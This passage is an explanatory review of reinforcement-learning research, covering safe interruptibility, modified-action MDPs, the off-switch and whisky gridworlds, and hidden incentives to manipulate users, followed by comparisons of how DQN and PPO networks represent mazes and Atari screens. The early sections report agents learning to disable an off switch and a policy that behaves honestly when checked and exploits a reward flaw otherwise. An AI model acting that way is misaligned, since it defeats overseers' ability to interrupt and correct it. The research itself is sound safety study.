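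*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. The owner still wants the robot to fetch boxes, but if the robot treats the shutdowns as part of the task, a trip is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is not a safe fix, because it can introduce another bias.

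Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in the environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be optimal without further interruptions, however often people interrupted it during training. The interruptions must leave the agent enough freedom to explore, so their probability may approach 1 only gradually. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions. Sarsa is not, but a small change to its update rule makes it safely interruptible.

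### Which action enters the update

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis beyond interruptions. Its modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. This function gives the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary task it equals $\pi(a|s)$. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

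Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of action values. After each step they move one entry towards a target:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\left[R_t + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1},A') - Q(S_t,A_t)\right].$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A_t$ is the action the environment actually carried out, so each entry describes what happens when that action is executed. The algorithms differ only in $A'$, the next action whose value is used in the target.

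Q-learning updates its values using the highest-valued action in the next state, so in the limit its table satisfies the Bellman equation behind DQN. $P_A$ does not appear in that equation, so interference does not change its solution. Interference does affect which actions the agent gets to try, and therefore how fast it learns, but the final values are the same as long as every action keeps occurring in every state. The agent learns the policy that would be best if the environment always carried out its choices.

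Sarsa's update target uses the agent's next action, which could mean either the action the policy chose or the one the environment received. Langlois and Everitt study both versions. Virtual Sarsa draws $A'$ from the policy, even if a supervisor then overrides that action. As exploration fades, the policy settles on the highest-valued action, so virtual Sarsa ends up with the same target and the same result as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is essentially Orseau and Armstrong's repaired Sarsa.

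Empirical Sarsa learns from the action the environment received, so its values reflect any interference at later steps. But each action's value assumes that the environment will execute that action, so when the algorithm chooses the action with the highest value, it ignores possible interference with that choice. It may also never converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor overrides one action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. The action looks best while its probability is below 1, so the policy moves towards it, but at probability 1 it looks worse than an alternative.

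Evolutionary search tries variations of the whole policy, measures the total reward of each, and moves towards those that scored well. It has no target for individual actions. Anything that changes the total reward therefore affects which policies it favours, including interference with the current action. If the search doesn't get stuck, it finds the policy that earns the most reward with the interference in place.

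The warehouse example shows the difference if we simplify it to a single choice without discounting, and treat rain as replacing "carry the box" with "shut down":

| Algorithm | What it uses to value going outside | Value of going outside | Choice (sorting pays 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | 1 | Goes outside |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action the policy chose | 1 | Goes outside |
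| Empirical Sarsa | The next action executed | 0.5 | Sorts boxes |
| Evolutionary search | Average total reward | 0.5 | Sorts boxes |

### A supervisor who checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt built an environment with a more intrusive supervisor to distinguish empirical Sarsa from evolutionary search. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent reaches reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

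Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from those policies and the 10% chance of landing in the other setting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but must abort | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but must abort | 0.6 |
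| Evolutionary search | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning does far worse and never adapts, because it computes its target as if the exploit will go through. Turner argued that policy gradients need not produce agents that seek reward, and here a value-based method produces an agent that doesn't even maximise reward.

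Evolutionary search finds a strategy of behaving well when tested and exploiting the flaw otherwise, which Langlois and Everitt describe as a kind of treacherous turn. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are obvious to the supervisor. This is reasonable as long as the check works, but an agent that ignores oversight keeps trying to exploit the flaw and would succeed the first time the check failed.

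The policies in this experiment are small tables of numbers with no representation of a supervisor. Evolutionary search selected the deceptive-looking combination because it scored best.

### The off switch and the whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind had already seen a similar split in neural networks. Their paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small grid environments, each designed to test one safety problem. The team trained one agent with A2C and another with Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on these environments. Both agents had small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units.

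In the off-switch environment, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short route crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off to the side disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the environment with an agent that reads text descriptions. It reports that the short route takes 8 steps, for a total reward of 42 if the agent gets through, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps, for a total of 38. An interrupted episode totals −100, so the short route averages −29, and an agent that maximises reward will press the button. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone and accept the risk of interruption.

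The A2C agent learned to press the button, and the Rainbow agent took the short route. But to get the Rainbow result, Leike and colleagues had to make a small change to which action their code records. Suppose the agent chooses "left" on the dangerous tile and the interruption turns this into "up". If the code records "up", then "left" keeps the high value it earned in uninterrupted episodes, and the agent still prefers the short route. If the code records "left", the bad outcome lowers the value of "left", and the agent starts to favor the detour to the button. Whether a Rainbow agent learns to disable the off switch therefore depends on which action the code records.

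The whisky environment instead tests whether an agent accounts for how an action will change its later behavior. A flask of whisky lies between the agent and a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky earns 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its later actions are random and it struggles to reach the gold. The agent does better by walking around the flask. Rainbow with its usual Q-learning target drank the whisky, because that target is calculated as if the agent will go straight to the gold afterwards. Rainbow with a Sarsa target learned to avoid it. This comparison isolates the effect of the target much better than comparing A2C with Rainbow, which also differ in their optimizers, their exploration and their use of old experience.

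Even the Q-learning version drank the whisky only because Leike and colleagues had switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. With three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. These sums include the results of its random actions, so they account for damage that a one-step target leaves out.

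Leike and colleagues explained these results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this is the wrong dividing line. They ran their four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both environments, using tables instead of networks. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolutionary search avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it sided with Q-learning. (Its behaviour in the off-switch environment was less stable than this suggests, as individual runs fluctuated between strategies, probably because of a fixed learning rate.)

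None of the four algorithms behaved as desired in both environments, as the derivation predicts. In both environments the agent's actions are altered, and each algorithm either accounts for such alterations at later steps or doesn't, so one that ignores the supervisor's interventions will also ignore damage to its own ability to act.

The designer can escape this trade-off by deciding case by case what counts as an intervention. If the code records the action a drunk agent chose rather than the random one that replaced it, the randomness becomes part of how the environment responds. Q-learning then learns to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. But the designer has to know in advance which alterations the agent should respect and which it should avoid. The method also fails if the alteration depends on the agent's policy in other states, as it does with the supervisor who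 checks a simulation.

It is unclear what these results imply for PPO or IMPALA. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt included one policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, in an extra experiment. The three available actions were worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to execute whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolutionary search learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle actions and averaged −0.54. Its update assumes that the executed action came from the policy, which is false here. Langlois and Everitt say REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms, but they leave a precise account to future work. Their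 theorems therefore do not explain the A2C agent's interest in the button, which is an observation about one agent.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) later tested the same choice of which action to record with deep networks in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated drone while a safety system overrode dangerous actions. They used DQN, PPO and two other algorithms, with ten seeds for each configuration. When the system replaced a dangerous action with a random safe one, agents on the drone task earned less reward if they learned from the replacement than if they learned from the action they had proposed. The agents did best when they learned from the proposed action and also received a penalty for each override.

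The penalty is meant to give agents a reason to avoid intervention, which is harmless when the only way to avoid it is to act safely. The agents had no off switch to disable, so the experiment doesn't show which algorithms would take extra steps to disable one. Krasowski and colleagues also averaged these results over the algorithms, and they measured reward and how often agents were overridden, not what the networks represented. Leike and colleagues also measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether a Rainbow agent that walks past the button represents the interruption but gives it no weight, or doesn't represent it at all.

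### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

An agent can also benefit from changing its own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal the incentive without changing the performance measure.

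Their test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but reduces the reward at the next step by 1. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it should maximise only immediate reward and defect. An agent that cooperates fails the test because it gives up immediate reward to improve its own future situation. Cooperation is undesirable here because it stands for behaviour like manipulating users.

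Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. The rewards and the discount factor did not change, but population-based training selects agents by how well they are doing at the end of an interval, when agents that cooperated earlier are doing better.

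A longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also emerged when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it is likely to be receiving the benefits. They tested the two explanations separately. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop, to maximise reward summed over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, so a longer time horizon can be enough by itself.

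To isolate the correlation between successive actions, one experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. If the previous action were random, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But the agent's own choices determine the previous action. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 the first time and −0.5 each time after that, which lowers its estimated value of defecting until it matches that of cooperating. The agent cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a specially chosen starting state and an artificial first memory. Without them, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the failure is possible but gives no reason to think it is common.

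In the REINFORCE version of this test, the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Such an agent cannot represent the future or plan for it, but it can still behave as if it were investing in its future, because the outer loop keeps the agents that happen to do so.

Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in supervised learning. A model had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, while models trained with the outer loop often sacrificed accuracy to make later predictions easier.

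The proposed remedy is context swapping. There is one copy of the environment for each learner, and the learners rotate through the copies at every step. An agent that cooperates then passes the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it survive selection. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most settings, though cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step.

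The recommendation experiment is closer to a real application, but still very simplified. A small neural network predicts which of ten types of article a user will click on. Showing users an article increases their interest in that type, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained under population-based training, and repeated this 20 times. The outer loop only replaced less accurate networks with copies of more accurate ones. Networks trained this way became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster.

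Better predictions might by themselves change users more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at equal levels of accuracy. The outer loop changed users less than ordinary training did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that holds more widely, testing a weak model could give false reassurance about a stronger one trained the same way. But the 60% figure is specific to this simulation, in which recommendations change users by design. Accuracy is also an imperfect basis for comparison, because a user base that has narrowed to one type of person is easier to predict.

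Context swapping failed in this simulation. It had no significant effect on how much users changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training was not used. The method relies on the copies of the environment staying similar, but here each copy's users drifted in a different direction, so a network adapted to one set of users could be switched to another with quite different tastes.

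## Experiments comparing the representations of DQN and PPO

A June 2026 study by Halvagal and colleagues compared the activations of trained networks as well as their behaviour. It is the most direct test so far of whether the same network encodes the same task differently when trained with DQN rather than PPO.

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the original mouse labyrinth as a branching set of tunnels with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which has a water port. Thirsty mice learned the way to the water after about ten drinks. The simulated version is a grid in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

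In both networks, the convolutional layers had 16 and 32 channels and the fully connected layers had 128 units each. Both algorithms used the same optimizer and learning rate, but their training differed in more than the loss. DQN trained for 10,000 episodes, or at most 2 million steps, and started with high value estimates to encourage exploration. PPO trained for 4 million steps. The experiment therefore compares two training setups that use the same network architecture.

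### What each network treats as similar

Halvagal and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to each layer after subtracting the average activation. They averaged the similarities over three sets of pairs: MDP-symmetric pairs, pairs with the same best action, and, as a baseline, all pairs.

In the DQN network, MDP-symmetric states had more similar activations than the baseline, mainly in the fully connected layers, while states with the same best action stayed near the baseline. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern, in which states with the same best action had similar activations and MDP-symmetric states were no more alike than average.

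The two sets of pairs overlap, so one effect could be a side effect of the other. Of all pairs, 2.4% are MDP-symmetric and 30% share a best action. Of the MDP-symmetric pairs, 62% also share a best action, but only 5% of the same-action pairs are MDP-symmetric.

If a network encoded only the best action, symmetric pairs would still look more alike than average, because they share an action about twice as often as pairs in general. They would exceed the average similarity by a little under half as much as same-action pairs would. If a network encoded only MDP symmetry, same-action pairs would exceed the average by only about 3% as much as symmetric pairs would, because so few same-action pairs are symmetric.

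The DQN result fits the second case. It can't be a side effect of encoding actions, because then the same-action pairs would have stood out even more. The PPO result is harder to explain. If the network had one pattern per action, the overlap should have raised the symmetric pairs well above the baseline, but it didn't. PPO's encoding must therefore be more complicated than a grouping by action, though the averages don't show how.

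The effect in DQN also grew with depth in the maze. Deep states are the most numerous, so they dominate the overall average.

### Is it the target or the data?

Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and Deep SARSA(n) on a smaller maze, with four levels instead of six and a random starting position in each episode, to separate the effect of the learning target from that of the data. Like DQN, Deep SARSA(n) encoded MDP-symmetric states alike, with only moderate similarity between same-action states. PPO again showed the reverse pattern. Learning from old experience therefore does not produce DQN's pattern.

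Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the value-based objective is the main cause. That is the most likely explanation, but DQN and Deep SARSA(n) share other differences from PPO. For example, neither trains an actor or samples its actions from a learned policy.

Halvagal and colleagues also had to add reward shaping, an extra reward based on how each step changes the distance to the goal, because Deep SARSA(n) passes information about the reward back only one step at a time. It isn't clear from their description whether DQN and PPO received the same extra reward. The shaping put the distance to the goal directly into the training signal, and MDP-symmetric states are always the same distance from the goal.

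### Timing, seeds and replication

The two patterns appear fairly early in training, before performance peaks, so the difference is not a result of training long after the task is solved. At first, both algorithms make the states in both sets of pairs more similar. Later, the DQN network keeps the similarity between symmetric states, and the PPO network keeps the similarity between same-action states.

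It is harder to know how much the result depends on chance, because the appendices list layer sizes, learning rates and training lengths for the labyrinth but not the number of seeds. We therefore can't compare the difference between DQN and PPO with the difference between two DQN runs. Halvagal and colleagues did find the same pattern when they retrained both algorithms on the smaller maze, which makes a fluke less likely.

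As of early December 2026, there seem to be no independent replications and no extension to the IMPALA algorithm. Since IMPALA's update is close to PPO's, its networks probably also group states by action, but this is a guess. Later work on MDP symmetry has mostly addressed a different question. For example, *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the symmetry into the method and doesn't test whether ordinary training produces it.

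### Structure, or just distance to the goal?

The biggest problem is interpreting the DQN result. Halvagal and colleagues describe DQN as encoding the structure of the task, but a network that only kept track of value would also encode symmetric states alike, because symmetric states always have the same optimal value. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), which uses symmetry to design networks, restates this standard theorem.

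The reverse doesn't hold, because two states can have the same value without being symmetric. Unfortunately, a branching maze has few such pairs. For example, a small tree could have an entrance, two junctions below it, four below those, and eight dead ends, one of which is the goal. It has 12 pairs of places at equal distances from the goal, and 8 of them are symmetric. In one of the other four pairs, both places are two steps from the goal, but one is a dead end and the other is a junction.

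Counted the same way, the junctions and dead ends of the full mouse labyrinth form 1,112 pairs at equal distances, of which 849 are symmetric. More than half of the symmetric pairs consist of dead ends in the half of the maze away from the goal, which are the least valuable places in the maze. A DQN network that represented all places very far from the goal alike would therefore score quite well on this measure of MDP symmetry.

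Predicting action values also encourages DQN to encode cells by their distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best move from a cell 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.61 and the worst has a value of 0.60, while the best move from a cell 5 steps away has a value of 0.96. The outputs therefore vary mostly with distance to the goal and very little with the choice of move.

The baseline doesn't help here, since it averages over all pairs, near and far. Halvagal and colleagues also made the comparison separately at each level of the tree, but places on the same level can be at different distances from the goal. In the small tree, the dead ends are 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps away. A better control would use the 263 pairs in the full labyrinth that have equal values but no symmetry. If DQN encodes these pairs as similarly as symmetric ones, it is encoding value, but if it encodes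 them less similarly, it has learned something about structure.

The difference would matter once the goal moved, because an agent could still use what it knew about how the maze branches, but its knowledge of the distance to the old goal would be mostly useless.

### PPO also learns values

PPO's critic also predicts values, yet representations were grouped by action in the shared layers and even in the critic's own head. Halvagal and colleagues suspect that the actor's signal overwhelmed the critic's. If so, the result may depend on the weight of the critic's error in the loss, which they don't report for the labyrinth. A larger weight might have made the shared layers' encoding more like DQN's. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) notes that the two objectives can interfere when they share layers, and addresses this by training the policy and the value function in separate phases.

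Training PPO at several values of this weight would be easy. Until someone does, the claim that PPO encodes policy symmetry is best read as applying to PPO with a particular balance between actor and critic. Using separate networks for the actor and critic would remove the competition between them.

Another group's experiment supports the idea that a policy gradient by itself groups states by action. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with REINFORCE on a tiny grid and examined the layer just before the output. States with the same best action converged to nearly identical activations. The average activations for the different actions spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible, which with four actions means a cosine of −1/3 between any two averages.

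Zhou and colleagues point out that a policy gradient resembles the loss used to train a classifier, with actions as the labels and each example weighted by its return. Classifiers are known to develop the same geometry. But the tiny grid was ideal, because the agent visited every state equally often and each action was best in the same number of states. The effect also appeared in a car-racing game, but not in Breakout or Pong. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a value-based agent for comparison, so their results support only the claim about PPO.

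### Weaker results in Cartpole and Pong

Halvagal and colleagues repeated their analysis on two tasks without exact symmetries between a few discrete states. In Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, they took 500 random states and mirrored each from left to right. Cartpole has no table of best actions, so they grouped states by the action the trained agent chose.

This time both networks grouped states by action. States with the same action had similar activations, and states with opposite actions had negative similarity. Only the DQN network also encoded mirrored states more alike than random pairs, even though mirrored states normally call for opposite pushes and the grouping by action works against their similarity. However, mirrored states have the same value, so this result also can't show whether the similarity comes from value or structure.

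In Cartpole, the PPO agent had completely separate networks for its actor and critic, so the critic could not have affected the actor's layers.

For Pong, Halvagal and colleagues used pretrained agents from a public collection and flipped the game screens from top to bottom. The DQN network's representations of a screen and its mirror image were slightly more similar than those of two random screens, and they were not grouped by action. The PPO network grouped screens by action, but only in its later layers and most strongly at the actor's output. We should expect grouping at the actor's output in any agent, since that output determines the action. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that the effect in DQN is weak because convolutional layers process small patches of the screen and may not capture a symmetry of the whole.

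The algorithms therefore differ most clearly in the labyrinth. In the other two tasks, DQN still encodes mirrored states somewhat alike and PPO does not. However, the finding that DQN's representations do not reflect actions does not hold in Cartpole.

### Does the difference help with new tasks?

If DQN learns symmetries, it might reuse them in another game with similar symmetries. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with Breakout and Space Invaders, which are roughly symmetric from left to right, and Pong, which is roughly symmetric from top to bottom. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and continued on another game. Each run lasted 20 million steps in total, with three seeds per condition. The table gives average scores near the end of training for agents trained without and with the first game.

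| First game → second game | Same mirror axis? | DQN without → with | PPO without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders → Breakout | Yes | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | Yes | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong → Breakout | No | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | No | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |
| Breakout → Pong | No | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
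| Space Invaders → Pong | No | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |

DQN did at least as well with the first game in five of six cases, and PPO did so in one. QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, benefited somewhat less than DQN.

Halvagal and colleagues note that DQN's best result came from transferring from Space Invaders to Breakout, where the mirror axis stays the same, and its one clear failure from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis changes. These two results fit their explanation, but the others in the table don't. DQN improved slightly in the three other transfers to or from Pong, although the axis changes in those too, and it gained nothing from Breakout to Space Invaders, where the axis stays the same. Most of these changes are also small compared with the variation between results. Of DQN's gains, only the one from Space Invaders to Breakout is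 larger than the standard deviations of both scores.

The advantage also disappeared with longer training. When the agents first played one game for 200 million steps, transfer was neutral or negative. Halvagal and colleagues think the networks had lost their ability to learn new things by then. They ran the longer experiment with only one seed.

In a separate test, they rotated the agents' observations. DQN's performance held up better than PPO's, again as expected if their explanation is right. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer only as a correlation. To test whether the link is causal, they suggest adding a loss that makes PPO encode MDP symmetry and checking whether its transfer improves, but they haven't done this yet.

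Earlier work gives reason to doubt that DQN is good at transfer in general. In *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, Sabatelli and Geurts (2021) transferred agents trained with two relatives of DQN between ten Atari games, and found that this mostly either didn't help or did harm. They also trained DQN on four versions of Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, all with the same left-right symmetry. Starting from an agent trained on another version never helped, and an agent moved from the basic game to an upside-down one could barely improve.

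Most of the DQN agents in Catch could not even transfer to the same game. Sabatelli and Geurts replaced the output layer of a trained network and kept training the whole network on the version of the game it had already learned. In three of four versions, it ended up clearly worse than a network trained from scratch. When they froze the earlier layers and trained only the new output layer, the agent recovered almost immediately. The earlier layers already contained what the agent needed, but when they were not frozen, the random output layer sent bad updates back through them. Halvagal and colleagues also replaced the output layer, so their transfer scores may partly reflect how well each algorithm tolerates this replacement.

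*How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020) likewise reports that the benefit of transferring DQN's layers between three Atari games varied a lot and depended on the direction of transfer. Transfer can change a lot even when the algorithm stays the same. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a small maze, froze their representations, and moved the goal. With the common ReLU activation function and no additional training tasks, the old representation made learning slower than starting from scratch, but it consistently helped with an activation function that keeps most units inactive. Switching the activation function made more difference than any of the additional tasks they tried.

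Lyle and colleagues found that value learning pushes networks towards treating states separately, which sounds like the opposite of learning symmetries. In one experiment, they varied the target but kept the teacher fixed, training new networks to copy either the values or the actions of trained DQN agents. Both kinds of copy were more likely than the original agents to keep choosing the same action under noise, and the copies trained on actions were the most robust. So value targets don't always generalise better than action targets.

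The two findings may be compatible. Lyle and colleagues found the effect in games with frequent rewards, while the labyrinth has a single reward. They also measured how updates spread between states rather than how similar the activations are. Nobody has made both measurements on the same networks. For now, the evidence that DQN and PPO encode the labyrinth differently is much stronger than the evidence that this makes either one better at new tasks.

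### A language model in the same maze

Halvagal and colleagues also gave a 15-place version of the maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model. They described the maze in text, asked the model to navigate to the goal, and compared its activations for different starting places. In all six prompt formats, the activations were similar for places with the same best action. When the prompt drew the maze as a text diagram, activations were more similar between MDP-symmetric places than between places that were only on the same level of the tree. The difference was smaller when the prompt listed the connections in order from the entrance, and did not appear when the list was shuffled.

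This experiment uses one model with one set of weights. The model was never trained on the maze, and only the prompt changes, so the experiment doesn't compare RL algorithms. Halvagal and colleagues speculate that further training with PPO or similar methods might make language models group situations more by action and less by structure. Testing this would require training copies of the same model with different algorithms and repeating the measurement.

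Such a test would also need to separate structure from value. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) fits a linear probe to a language model's activations in a grid maze to predict how far each possible move would leave the model from the goal, then compares the probe with a simple rule that ignores walls. A similar probe of the labyrinth networks could show how much of the similarity between symmetric states remains after accounting for distance.

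## Experiments comparing what agents attend to and how they behave

The labyrinth experiments compared which places a network encodes alike. Beylier and colleagues instead tested which parts of the screen a network relies on, and whether that affects how the agent plays when the screen changes. They trained A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four Atari games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman), with ten agents per algorithm in each game. Every agent's network had three convolutional layers followed by a hidden layer of 512 units, and only the output layer differed.

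"Attention" here means the share of a saliency map that falls on each object on the screen. These networks have no attention layers like those in language models.

### How an attention profile works

The method starts with 50 game screens that show every object of interest without overlap. In Breakout, these objects are the ball, paddle, bricks and displayed score. Labels mark which pixels belong to each object.

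For each screen, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the 512 hidden units according to how much each contributed. Beylier and colleagues keep the smallest set of units that accounts for 90% of the total. They trace each of these units back to the screen separately and add up the relevance that lands on each object. They then weight each unit by its contribution to the output and average over the screens:

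$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of screens, $S$ the set of units kept, $R_k(x)$ the contribution of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ the share of that unit's relevance that falls on object $o$. Suppose $S$ contains only two units, with contributions of 0.6 and 0.4. If 70% of the first unit's relevance and 20% of the second's fall on the bricks, the attention on the bricks is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

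Beylier and colleagues measured every agent on the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change in an agent's profile must come from its weights. The screens came from games played by trained and untrained A2C agents. DQN agents may rarely see such positions, so the researchers repeated the Breakout analysis with fresh screens at each measurement. Some of the peaks during training changed in size, but the final profiles were much the same.

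### Bricks in Breakout

Early in training, agents using all four algorithms shifted their attention away from the bricks and the score and towards the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents shifted attention back to the bricks until the bricks received about 60% of it, compared with about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

Weaker play probably doesn't explain the value-based agents' high attention to bricks. The DQN agents levelled off at a score of about 200, while the QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached about 400. QR-DQN is also a value-based method, and its agents still had high attention to bricks.

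*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) lacks such a control. It reports that DQN's saliency maps in the platform game CoinRun were diffuse, while those of a curiosity-driven agent highlighted platform edges and collectibles. But DQN's reward stayed low and flat throughout training, so its diffuse maps may reflect the agent's failure to learn the task rather than the algorithm's effect on the network.

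To find out whether the agents depended on the bricks, Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the agent plays as well as before, and −1 means it scores nothing. For DQN and QR-DQN the value approached −1 during training, while for A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any algorithm. The value-based agents therefore failed when the change affected the object that dominated their saliency maps, but not after every change to the picture.

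Three other saliency methods also showed high attention to bricks in DQN and QR-DQN. One of them, SmoothGrad, gave the bricks more weight in the A2C and PPO agents too. Beylier and colleagues think SmoothGrad may spread relevance from the ball and the score display onto nearby bricks.

### How clearly the algorithms separate

The differences were not limited to Breakout. For each game, Beylier and colleagues calculated the distance between the final profiles of every pair of agents. Forty agents make 780 pairs, which a test called ANOSIM ranks from the most similar to the least similar. The test's statistic is

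$$R = \frac{\bar r_B - \bar r_W}{390},$$

where $\bar r_B$ is the average rank of pairs trained with different algorithms, $\bar r_W$ is the average rank of pairs trained with the same one, and 390 is half the number of pairs. $R$ is 1 if every same-algorithm pair is more similar than every mixed pair, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. It was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman.

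To see whether chance could produce such values, the test shuffles the algorithm labels among the 40 agents and recalculates $R$. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles. If $b$ of them give an $R$ at least as high as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{99 + 1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling as one of the 100 possibilities, so $p$ cannot fall below 1/100, even if no shuffle comes close. All four games had $p = 0.01$, so no shuffle matched the real labels in any of them. The value looks borderline only because there were so few shuffles, and $R$ is a better measure of the size of the differences.

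The statistics also show that the divide between value-based and policy-gradient methods can't fully explain the differences between profiles. If A2C's profiles were indistinguishable from PPO's, and DQN's from QR-DQN's, $R$ would be at most about 0.67. It was higher in every game, so profiles must also differ within at least one of these pairs. If A2C and PPO differ, their settings are probably much of the cause, since Huang and colleagues proved that A2C is a special case of PPO.

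Changing the task while keeping the algorithm fixed can separate agents just as clearly. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 A2C agents on each of two versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version the second ball had no effect on reward, and in the other the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. The profiles of the two groups separated with an $R$ of 0.97. When 20 agents from each version had to choose between the balls, they mostly went for the one with more attention. (Reward was not quite the only difference, because in the second version the extra ball also passed through the opponent's paddle.)

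### The learning rule or the replay buffer?

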